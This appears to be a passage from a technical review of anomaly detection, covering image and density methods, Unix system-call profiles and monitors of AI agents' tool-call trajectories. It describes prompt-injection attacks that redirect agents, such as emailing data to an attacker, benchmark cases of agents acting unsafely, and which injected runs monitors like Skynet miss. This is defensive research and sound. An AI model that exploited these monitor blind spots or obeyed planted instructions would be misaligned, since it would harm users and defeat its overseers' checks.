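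Dinomaly2 also partly accounts for context. A car is normal on a highway but not on a sidewalk, and a single model might learn to accept cars and sidewalks in any combination. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues subtract a summary of the whole image from each patch's features, so the same patch has different features in different surroundings. This works like a conditional baseline that needs no category labels. On VisA, another set of product photographs, adding this step alone to a basic version of the model raised the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.974.

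### When anomalies have a high probability

Most of these detectors score an image by a distance or a reconstruction error. If an anomaly is defined as a point where normal data have a low probability density, a more direct method is to train a model to estimate that density and flag images where it is low. Some neural networks, such as flow models, can do this for whole images. A flow model turns an image into random noise through a series of reversible steps, and calculates the image's density from the density of the noise and how much each step stretches or compresses the space.

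Researchers found that such models often assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. In a well-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. A detector that flags low densities would rank nearly all of the house-number photographs as very normal.

One explanation is that the most probable point can be very unlike a typical observation. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a plain gray picture. But almost all random images from this distribution lie about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from that point. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) therefore tests whether an image is typical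 of the distribution, so a density can be suspicious if it is too high or too low. An anomaly with a typical density can still pass this test.

Zhang (2021) argues instead that estimation error in the models is a more plausible cause than any flaw in the idea of flagging low densities. If so, a model that estimated the density correctly might not assign such high densities to the foreign images.

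Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, argue that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the data are represented. If a reversible function changes x into y, the density changes too:

p(y) = p(x)/|dy/dx|

For images, the density at x is divided by the factor by which the function stretches the space around x. This factor usually differs from point to point, so dividing by it can change which of two images has the higher density.

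For example, suppose a factory makes metal cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimeters, and the probability density of edge length x is x/4. The largest cubes then have three times the probability density of the smallest. If an engineer records the volume, x³, instead, the probability density becomes (x/4)/(3x²) = 1/(12x), because volume changes with edge length at a rate of 3x². The largest cubes then have a third of the probability density of the smallest. A detector that flags the 1% of cubes with the lowest probability density therefore flags the smallest cubes if it uses edge length and the largest if it uses volume, even though both measurements contain the same information and both densities are correct.

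Edge length may be the natural way to represent cubes for a particular purpose. Choosing it is then part of defining an anomaly, because density alone does not determine which cubes are abnormal. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that people who build detectors should state such prior knowledge explicitly. Zhang's analysis supports this conclusion with a proof that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which anomalies matter.

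One way to state the assumption is to specify how anomalies are likely to be distributed, then divide the density of normal data by the density of anomalies. A change of representation divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For instance, if the engineer expects faulty cubes to be mostly large, the ratio ranks the cubes in the same order whether the records give edge length or volume. The quality of the ranking is limited by the accuracy of that expectation.

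Nearest-neighbor scores also depend on how the images are represented, because the features determine which images are close together. Bergman and colleagues found that the method performed poorly on raw pixels and well on features from a network trained on ImageNet. The people who labeled ImageNet had decided which differences between pictures matter, and the features carried those decisions over to CIFAR-10.

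## Separate profiles for programs, workflows and tasks

Before training a separate image detector for each category, someone has to label the categories. On a computer, the label often already exists because the operating system records which program is running. Since the 1990s, security researchers have used that record to build a baseline of normal behavior, called a profile, for each program. Developers of monitors for AI agents now build profiles for particular workflows and tasks.

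### System calls in Unix programs

A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) uses short sequences of these calls to describe the normal behavior of privileged programs, which can access parts of the computer that ordinary users cannot.

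Most earlier anomaly detectors profiled users. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, argue that programs behave more consistently than users. A mail program does one limited job in much the same way every day, whereas a user does many things and may change habits.

To build a profile, the researchers slide a window along a trace of calls and list which calls follow which. Suppose a program makes these eight calls in normal operation:

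open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit looks up a resource limit. With a look-ahead of three, the first open contributes read at position 1 and mmap at positions 2 and 3. The second open contributes getrlimit, mmap and close, in that order. Repeating this for every call gives the complete profile.

| Call | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
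|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |
| close | – | – | – |

If a new trace has open instead of mmap as its fourth call, four of its pairs are missing from the table: open followed by open at position 3, read followed by open at position 2, open followed by open at position 1, and open followed by getrlimit at position 2. A trace of L calls with a look-ahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The anomaly score is the share of pairs missing from the profile, 4/18 or 22%.

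Forrest and colleagues ran most of their tests on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages to collect reference data, varying the length and content and including some messages that bounced and some that went to a forwarding address. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the profile had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Unix had about 180 system calls, so a table of every possible entry would have 180 × 180 × 5 = 162,000 entries and would accept any trace.

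The researchers then compared other traces with the profiles, again using a window of six.

| Trace | Profile | Share of pairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven other programs in normal use | sendmail | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Successful attacks on sendmail | sendmail | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Successful attack on the printing program lpr | lpr | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
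| Accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | sendmail | 1.8% |

All seven programs differed more from sendmail's profile than any of the attacks did. A single profile for the whole computer would have to allow these larger differences, so an attack that made sendmail behave like a file-transfer program might look normal.

A configuration mistake caused the forwarding loop, but it scored higher than some of the successful attacks because the score measures how unfamiliar a trace is, whatever the cause. Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behavior from legal behavior, which is anything the program's code allows. For example, a program that runs out of disk space may follow an error routine written for that purpose, but the researchers still want an alarm.

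Sendmail's normal traces had no missing pairs only because the researchers had kept adding new patterns to the profile until no new ones appeared. This does not show how often real mail would raise a false alarm. Hofmeyr and colleagues think collecting every normal variation is probably impossible, and in their follow-up they also traced programs in everyday use to study false alarms.

### An automaton of permitted tool calls

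*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) gives each deployed AI agent a profile based on its tool calls, which resemble a program's system calls. A program compiles records of runs that someone has verified as harmless into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Each state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it.

Suppose a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If no recorded run goes straight from reading a ticket to sending an email, the automaton has no transition between those steps, and a gateway blocks the email call before it runs.

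Each move also has conditions on the values the agent passes to the tool, which the Unix profiles did not check. A number must lie within the recorded range, widened by 5% at each end. If past refunds ran from $10 to $200, the gateway accepts anything from $9.50 to $210. A value from a fixed list must match one in the records, and free text must be close in meaning to earlier text. Sensitive values, such as file paths, must match a recorded value exactly.

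An agent with 15 tools could have up to 50,625 states, but 500 normal runs produced 450, with 620 moves between them. Dang built a profile from 400 runs and tested it on another 100. Two of the 100 tasks failed because the gateway blocked a call they needed (2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%).

Most of the attacks in the evaluation tried to plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The three structured workflows were customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. For comparison, Dang tested Aegis, an existing defense that checks each call separately.

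| Agent's work | Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Structured workflows | None | 79.0% |
| Structured workflows | Aegis | 12.8% |
| Structured workflows | Automaton | 2.2% |
| Travel planning | Automaton | 8.6% |
| Research | Automaton | 12.6% |

Structured workflows suit the method because the same few sequences recur. A few hundred runs cover most of them, so the gateway can block everything else without stopping much legitimate work. A research agent instead chooses each search based on what the last one found. The one in the test had 64 tools, and its profile had 1,120 states and 1,650 moves, which gave an attacker more permitted behavior to exploit. The 2.0% failure rate comes from the customer-service agent alone, so it's unclear how much legitimate research the gateway would block.

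The number of earlier tools that each state includes as context also matters. Dang tested this with attacks whose calls each look ordinary on their own. All of these attacks succeeded when each state included one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Adding more context made the profile too fragmented, and the share of normal tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four earlier tools and 7.1% with five.

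### Scoring a plan against its task

A general-purpose agent has no fixed workflow to compile into an automaton, but it has a task, usually stated in the user's own words. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a detector to use that task. The training data were 5,752 good trajectories from two public collections, one of plain-language steps for businesses such as banks and phone companies and one of structured tool calls. The main test had 1,000 good trajectories and 836 anomalous ones, which GPT-5 had made by adding one to three wrong steps to good trajectories. In one anomalous trajectory, an agent handling a customer's phone contract also searches for new applications to download.

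Advani first tried to detect outliers without considering the task. A small language model turned each step of a trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning. Advani averaged these embeddings to represent the whole trajectory, then ran three standard outlier detectors on the averages. Their F1 scores were 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53, compared with about 0.63 for flagging every trajectory in the test.

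Averaging the steps of a trajectory hides a wrong step among the right ones. In a ten-step trajectory, changing one step moves the average only a tenth as far as the step itself moves. Reordering the steps also leaves the average unchanged.

The second attempt measured how well a trajectory fits its task. Advani trained the language model to give a task and its own trajectory similar embeddings, which raised F1 to about 0.82. This baseline is conditional on the task, so searching for applications is normal when setting up a phone but not when changing a contract. The score still did not depend on the order of steps in the trajectory.

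The final model adds order. One network turns the task description into 128 numbers, t, and another reads the steps in sequence and turns them into 128 numbers, s. A third network tries to reconstruct the steps from s. Training minimizes

max[0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1] + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where d is distance and s′ comes from a trajectory for a different task. The first term is zero once the right trajectory is closer to the task than the wrong one by at least 1. The second is low for sequences put together like those in the reference data. On validation data, the first term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the second alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92.

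In the main test, the final model had an F1 of 0.88 on the plain-language trajectories and 0.94 on the structured ones. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 10% of normal trajectories in the first group and 4% in the second. Advani also tested it on two outside collections, where it caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal runs, so these tests could not measure false-alarm rates.

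The model does worse on long trajectories. Its F1 was 0.96 for those with two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten, which Advani attributes to compressing every trajectory into 128 numbers, whatever its length. Gemini Flash 1.5, an older general-purpose language model, scored 0.95 when Advani asked it to judge the trajectories in the main test. The specialized model's main advantage is speed, since it takes 32 milliseconds per trajectory and Gemini takes 603.

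### Steps that can come in either order

Checking the order of steps causes false alarms when the order doesn't matter. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that directs patients to departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. A profile built only from runs that consult orthopedics first would flag a run that consults psychiatry first.

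When two tools appear in either order in normal runs, the method puts them on the same level. It then splits each run into units, each containing the opening steps and one department. The agent can consult 18 departments, so there are 306 ways to visit two of them, counting order, but 18 units cover them all. Consulting a department before analyzing the symptoms is still an anomaly. A language model also checks each unit against conditions drawn from normal runs, such as that knee pain leads to orthopedics.

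With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for an agent that handles purchasing requests. When Liu and colleagues removed the levels, the clinic's F1 fell to 0.756. With another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, removing the levels lowered the clinic's F1 from 0.948 to 0.499. However, splitting runs into units may miss cases where each step is normal but the combination is wrong, such as refunding an order and also replacing it.

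### Profiles with little data

Every split leaves less reference data for each profile. Dang's automaton drops any state with fewer than three recorded onward moves, because so few examples give unreliable limits. Suppose a legitimate workflow makes up 0.5% of runs. In 400 runs it would appear twice on average, with about a 68% chance of appearing fewer than three times. If that happened, the automaton would leave out the steps unique to that workflow, and the agent could not complete it. This is the rare-mode problem from the chemical plant, except that the gateway stops the work instead of just raising an alarm.

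About 65% of the calls the gateway wrongly blocked belonged to rare tool sequences. When Dang enlarged the collection from 500 runs to 5,000, the share of normal tasks that failed fell from 2.0% to 0.2%, while the attack success rate stayed low at 2.6%. In 5,000 runs, the workflow in the example would appear about 25 times and almost certainly stay in the profile. Many agents will not have that many verified runs, especially for unusual tasks.

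New tools create the same shortage. In a simulation, Dang randomly replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, and 24.0% of normal tasks then failed. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8%. Dang estimates that an analyst would need 8.75 hours to approve them, at 90 seconds each. That may be enough for routine work, but the analyst, like the chemical plant's operator, could approve something harmful by mistake.

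Broader profiles need less data, but they bring back the problem of pooling. If nobody has recorded which task each run belongs to, an algorithm must also group the runs.

### Context that behavior does not reveal

Sometimes the behavior in a profile does not contain the difference that matters. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied this problem while trying to find AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They describe what a detector can observe about a program p as

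x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β(p) is its behavior, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) is the identity of the software and of the remote services it contacts. Two programs are behavioral twins if β is the same for both and ι is different. A detector that uses only β must give both the same score. If one is an AI agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm, and its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5. The K-chart had the same limitation with vibrations that were normal at one speed and faulty at another.

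Canale and Soulis built three pairs of twin scripts. Each script kept a connection open to its remote service and regularly sent a harmless command to the computer's shell.

| Script | Service the agent contacted | Service its twin contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Anthropic's language models | An index of Python packages |
| Node.js | Anthropic's language models | A registry of JavaScript packages |
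| PowerShell | Mistral's language models | Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft's cloud services |

Two of the rules tested use only behavior. Both match a program that has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell, but one applies only to programs that run scripts. In all five runs, both rules flagged all three agents and all three twins. They also flagged an ordinary software installation, which downloads files and runs commands too.

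Canale and Soulis's own detector also identifies the remote service. In the full test, it found all 12 agents in at least three of the five runs and flagged none of the nine harmless programs. But the test ran on one laptop, and the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing some of its errors there, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. The two rules' failure on the twins is more certain, because it follows from how the pairs were built. But real agents and ordinary scripts are rarely exact twins, and Canale and Soulis accept that finer details, such as the timing of a language model's replies, might separate them.

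A detector can't always identify a service either. For some providers, Windows keeps the name behind a connection for only one to five minutes, so a detector that scans once an hour will usually miss it.

Identical tool calls can also have different origins. Two agents may send the same email to the same address, one because its user supplied the address and the other because it found the address on a web page. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defense that records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. The two emails would therefore have different records.

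Such a record does not help if the wrong person is giving the instructions. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder using someone else's account, because the privileged programs would run as usual. They suggested profiling individual users in these cases, although users' behavior varies more than programs' behavior and changes more over time.

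## A multi-agent monitor with 150 normal modes

A separate profile for each workflow works only if each run is labeled with its workflow. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no such labels. Skynet sorts normal runs into 150 modes and flags a new run if it is too far from all of them. Zhang and colleagues expected many modes because some agents answer a question in a short loop of reasoning and tool calls, while others carry out long research projects or debate one another.

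Skynet is a monitor for systems in which a planning agent divides a task and delegates the parts to other agents. One bad step, such as a flawed plan or an instruction planted by an attacker, can affect many later ones, because other agents act on its results. Skynet therefore scores the whole run instead of each step.

### Turning a run into numbers

Skynet first turns the record of a run into a graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a message, and each edge links a step to one that follows it or depends on it. Suppose a planner asks a research agent for hotel prices, the research agent searches the web, and the planner passes the results to a writing agent. The edges show the order of the steps, the two delegations, and the flow of the prices from the search to the writing agent.

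Two neural networks then process the graph. The semantic encoder uses each step's labels, which give the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. The structural encoder uses the shape of the graph, such as how many links a step has and how far it is from the start and end of the run. Each network repeatedly combines each step's numbers with those of its neighbors and then produces one list of numbers for the whole run.

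Zhang and colleagues keep the two networks separate because an anomaly may appear only in the actions themselves or only in how they are arranged. An attack may arrange ordinary actions in an unusual way, and a failing agent may get individual steps wrong while following the usual arrangement.

### Training with altered copies

The networks train on normal runs and altered copies of them. Some alterations leave a run normal, such as hiding unimportant details, swapping two steps that don't depend on each other, or cutting the run short. Others break one of four rules that normal runs follow:

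- Agents keep to their roles. The altered copy gives an action to the wrong agent.
- Information comes from the expected source. The altered copy takes one step's input from somewhere else.
- Handoffs between agents are complete. The altered copy adds or removes one.
- Runs don't go on indefinitely. The altered copy extends a series of retries.

For each normal run, let h be the semantic encoder's output, h⁺ its output for a copy that is still normal, and h′ its output for any run in the comparison. Training minimizes the average of

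−log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, h′)/τ)]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. The sum covers the normal copy, the rule-breaking copies and the normal copies of other runs. Suppose τ is 0.1, the normal copy has a similarity of 0.9, and there is only one rule-breaking copy to compare it with. If that copy also has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If its similarity falls to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. The structural encoder trains in the same way.

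The training data contain no real attacks or failures, but the rule-breaking copies reflect assumptions about what anomalies look like. Zhang and colleagues chose the four rules partly because known problems break them. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's input, often breaks the rules about roles and sources.

### Distance to the nearest mode

After training, Skynet joins the two lists of numbers into one, z = [h; √λ t], where t is the structural encoder's output and λ is 1.2. This gives squared differences in structure 1.2 times the weight of squared differences in meaning.

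A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the training runs into 150 groups. It starts with 150 centers, assigns each run to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its runs, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The anomaly score of a new run G is its squared distance from the nearest center:

S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − c(k)‖²

where c(k) is the center of mode k. In the earlier example of a machine with settings that average 0 and 10, a reading of 5 would score 25, while normal readings would score about 1 on average.

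Skynet flags a run if its score S(G) exceeds a threshold η. As in the K-chart, η is a high percentile of the scores in the reference data. For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, about 45 of the 4,494 training runs would score above η. All 150 modes share this threshold.

### Detection results

The normal runs came from a collection that Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Trial and Error*, a study of how agents can learn from failure. They are successful or high-scoring demonstrations in text-based simulations of an online shop, elementary science experiments and a household. Zhang and colleagues used 4,494 of these runs for training, 562 for validation and 562 for testing.

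The 808 anomalies in Skynet's test came from three other collections. Of these, 111 came from *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether agents act unsafely in 349 simulated environments, for instance by turning off every fire alarm in a building. Another 200 came from AgentErrorBench, which *AgentDebug* introduced as a set of failed runs on household tasks, online shopping and questions for a general assistant. The remaining 497 were unsafe runs from the synthetic collection in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

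The table compares Skynet with three of the six other detectors in the test. F-GAE is a general method that reconstructs graphs and flags those it reconstructs badly. Guardian models how interactions between agents develop over time. TraceAegis is the method that checked the order of the clinic agent's steps.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Recall on Agent-SafetyBench | Recall on AgentErrorBench | Recall on ATBench |
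|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 0.89% | 100% | 100% | 82.7% |
| F-GAE | 2.14% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% |
| TraceAegis | 3.38% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% |
| Guardian | 0.18% | 100% | 100% | 18.3% |

Skynet's false-alarm rate of 0.89% corresponds to five of the 562 normal test runs. Because five is such a small count, the true rate for runs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.1%. Even a rate of 0.89% would produce many false alarms in a system that handles millions of runs.

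Guardian also detected every anomaly in the first two benchmarks, with only one false alarm, so those anomalies were easy to separate from the normal runs. Skynet's advantage over Guardian is on ATBench. Its advantage over F-GAE, which had 12 false alarms, is mainly that it had fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues report that F-GAE had a recall of 86.9% on all 808 anomalies, but F-GAE's results on the three benchmarks add up to 726 detections, or 89.9%, slightly more than Skynet's 722. Skynet and F-GAE used different rules to set their thresholds, but when Zhang and colleagues varied the thresholds, Skynet had the higher recall at low false-alarm rates.

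Skynet takes 0.08 seconds on average to score a complete run. It can also score a run after every step. Zhang and colleagues measured this at four points, where the average time ranged from 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. The recall and false-alarm rates above are for one score per run. Scoring after every step would probably raise the false-alarm rate per run because each score is another chance for a false alarm, as with yearly tests of doctors.

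### One center instead of 150

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of multiple modes by replacing the 150 centers with a single reference point. Recall on the 808 anomalies fell from 94.8% to 65.6%, meaning 236 more were missed, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.71%. Using a single reference point causes the same problem as pooling the two settings of the machine.

These figures come from a separate run, in which the full version of Skynet had higher recall than the 89.4% it reached in the main test. Both runs used the same data, so results evidently vary by at least five percentage points between runs. Removing the structural encoder or the rule-breaking copies lowered recall by about four points, which could be chance, but the 29-point loss from using a single center is much too large to be chance.

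However, the experiment probably makes a single center look worse than it is. Skynet's training pushes different normal runs apart, and the single center replaced the 150 only during scoring. A single center might work better with a network trained to gather all normal runs around one point, as Deep SVDD does with images. This may help explain why Singh and colleagues often got better results from one image detector than from several.

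### The anomalies Skynet missed

All 86 missed anomalies came from ATBench. The benchmark classifies each unsafe run by where the problem began.

| Where the problem began | Runs | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that does something harmful | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| Malicious instructions inside the user's prompt | 39 | 2 | 94.9% |
| Malicious instructions in a tool's description | 52 | 5 | 90.4% |
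| Corrupted output from a tool | 44 | 5 | 88.6% |
| A harmful request from the user | 61 | 9 | 85.2% |
| Unreliable information | 64 | 12 | 81.3% |
| The agent's own errors | 135 | 33 | 75.6% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 77 | 20 | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the runs in the last two groups look the most like normal ones. Suppose an agent reads a web page, writes a summary and emails it to a colleague. If a hidden instruction on the page gets the agent to email the summary to an attacker instead, the agent takes the same steps with the same tools, and only the address changes. Skynet's graph records that the agent sent an email but has no label for whether the address was right. It also has no label for whether the agent made up a figure in the summary. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate check of the content.

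This explanation doesn't account for AgentErrorBench, where Skynet caught all 200 failures, including agents' own errors, 13 of them hallucinations. In ATBench, Skynet missed a quarter of the agents' own errors. Something other than the type of error must therefore affect how easy a failed run is to detect, possibly the collection it came from.

### Normal and anomalous runs from different collections

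Every normal run in the test came from Song and colleagues' collection, and every anomaly came from somewhere else. A detector that only checked whether a run came from that collection would have 100% recall on all three benchmarks and no false alarms. Skynet's results therefore don't show how much of its score comes from detecting harmful or faulty behavior rather than unfamiliar tools, tasks and record formats.

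The collections differ in many ways, including their tools. An agent in the online shop can only search and click, while the ATBench runs use 1,954 different tools. Skynet's semantic encoder takes the tool as one of its inputs, so an unfamiliar tool alone could move a run away from every mode.

Zhang and colleagues used these benchmarks because independent groups had released them, which prevents researchers from designing the training data and the test to suit each other. This is a good reason to use outside anomalies, but it doesn't require all the normal runs to come from a different collection. For the competing graph detectors, Zhang and colleagues also guarded against shortcuts by removing the raw text and adjusting for graph size, but they kept the tools and action types.

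Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, advise against mixing data from incompatible sources. They give the example of a network monitor that learns to detect a range of network addresses instead of attacks, because many attacks in its training data come from one region. A fifth of the 30 leading computer security papers they reviewed had misleading correlations of this general kind.

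*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured such an effect in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The data came from 18 collections, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a collection left out of training. Another classifier correctly identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

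Fomin's classifiers trained on both malicious and harmless prompts, so they could learn which collections were malicious. Skynet can't learn this because it trains only on normal runs. But its score measures distance from those runs, so any difference between the collections can raise the score, even one unrelated to safety.

ATBench also contains 503 safe runs, which can be used to check how often Skynet flags safe behavior. Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenarios. In the safe versions, the danger is absent or the agent handles it correctly. Skynet's recall of 82.7% would be impressive if it flagged about 1% of the safe runs, but nearly meaningless if it flagged 80% of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test.

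Results from language models suggest the test would be much harder. Li and colleagues asked 17 models to judge all 1,000 runs. The best, GPT-5.4, caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but its precision of 68.5% implies it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Skynet's recall is similar and its false-alarm rate is far lower, but its normal runs involved shopping, science experiments and housework.

Some evidence suggests that Skynet responds to more than the collection. It accepted 86 ATBench runs as normal despite the differences in tools, and its recall varied with the source of the problem. However, this evidence is weak because runs with different kinds of problem may also differ in length and tools.

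AgentErrorBench comes closest to a fair comparison because the online shop and the household appear in both the normal and the failed runs, but different agents may have produced the two sets. In the shop, many of the normal runs came from GPT-4, and Song and colleagues kept only those that scored above 0.7 out of 1. A better test would compare successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same tasks. Song and colleagues' method could supply both, since they had an agent attempt its training tasks and collected its failures.

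### One threshold for all modes

The 4,494 training runs average about 30 per mode. As in the chemical plant, a shared threshold can produce very different false-alarm rates in different modes. Suppose each run is described by two numbers, which follow Gaussian distributions around the center of its mode. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 in the modes that account for 90% of runs, and 2 in the other modes. A threshold that flags 1% of runs overall would flag about 10% of runs in the more variable modes and about 0.01% in the steadier ones.

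The monitor would also miss more anomalies in the steadier modes, because a run would have to be 4.3 standard deviations from the center to raise an alarm, compared with 3.0 if those modes had their own 1% threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each mode, as Islam and Carden did for the chemical plant, would require more data than Skynet has. Even if the threshold were the highest score among a mode's 30 training runs, about one in 31 new normal runs would exceed it. All five false alarms in the test data could have come from a single mode, and the 562 test runs are too few to estimate each mode's false alarm rate because they average fewer than four per mode.

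The k-means algorithm doesn't make groups of equal size, so some modes probably have far fewer than 30 runs. Each center is the average of its own training runs, so those runs tend to lie closer to it than new runs do. In a mode with 30 training runs, a new run's squared distance from the center is on average about 7% larger than a training run's. With five training runs, it is 50% larger. Rare modes are therefore likely to have more false alarms than one would expect from the training scores.

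### Legitimate tasks outside the 150 modes

A new kind of legitimate task could also be far from every center, like an unseen mode in the chemical plant. If a company gave its agents a calendar tool for the first time, runs that used it might raise alarms. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reference data represent normal behavior but need not include every example. They also suggest that a detector trained on one system could work on another if a small program converted the records to the same format. Skynet could then process the new system's runs, but those runs could still be far from the old system's modes.

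Delegation between agents may fall outside Skynet's 150 normal modes. The modes come from Song and colleagues' runs, each of which involves a single agent that acts and receives replies from a simulated environment, so they contain no examples of a planner handing work to other agents. Zhang and colleagues' test does not show how often Skynet would flag such runs when nothing is wrong.

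## Internal activations of language models with two behaviors

Skynet evaluates a run by the steps its agents take, so it can miss a harmful run whose steps look ordinary. A monitor with access to the language model can also use the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute between reading a prompt and producing a word. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses these to flag cases where a model reaches its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal.

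Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model predicts what several cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the reference data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. A thief could produce the same pictures by leaving a fake or tampering with the cameras, but the model would then predict those pictures for a different reason. A detector that recognized the normal reason could flag the theft without any examples of theft.

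ARC distinguishes this from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may handle an unusual input in the normal way or a familiar one in an abnormal way. A detector that could tell unusual inputs from abnormal handling would accept new kinds of legitimate work, which the baselines in earlier sections tend to flag. But nobody has precisely defined a model's reason for an output, so most experiments apply ordinary anomaly scores to activations, and an unfamiliar input can change the activations too.

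### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Testing such a detector requires a model with two known ways of reaching an answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models on questions that each name a character. The model should answer correctly if the name is Alice and follow a faulty rule if it is Bob.

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
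|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Add one to the first digit of the true sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 |
| Population | Does this city have more than a given number of people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of the prime meridian |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words |
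| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradict if the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question correct? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying text |

Bob's answers are often right, for example when the city is both northern and eastern. The detector should flag these cases too, because the model reached the right answer by the wrong rule.

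Mallen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict Alice's answers from the activations in each layer. They fitted a single Gaussian to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score. With the best kinds of probe, the average AUROC for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's was 0.95. However, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging prompts without that name.

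### New names and harder questions

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They chose 16 names for characters who answer correctly and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task.

The detectors' reference data, which Johnston and colleagues call trusted data, came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used only four of the correct characters' names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other 12 names from each group, so even normal test cases differed from the reference data in both difficulty and character name.

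An earlier report on these experiments by EleutherAI, the research group that ran them, shows this shift in Mistral's activations on the population task. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated normal cases from anomalous ones, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated easy normal cases from hard ones.

The shift can cause false alarms that AUROC doesn't reflect, because AUROC involves no threshold. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for easy normal cases, 2 for hard normal cases and 5 for anomalies. The AUROC for separating anomalies from hard normal cases is 0.98. But if an engineer sets the threshold to flag 1% of the easy cases, the detector flags 37% of the hard normal ones. Mallen and colleagues noted that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the trusted data contain only easy cases.

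On two tasks, the shift was larger than Johnston and colleagues intended. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the test questions. The population task had a similar reversal. A detector trained on such data could flag an example because its answer was unfamiliar, even if the model reasoned in the usual way.

### Features and anomaly scores

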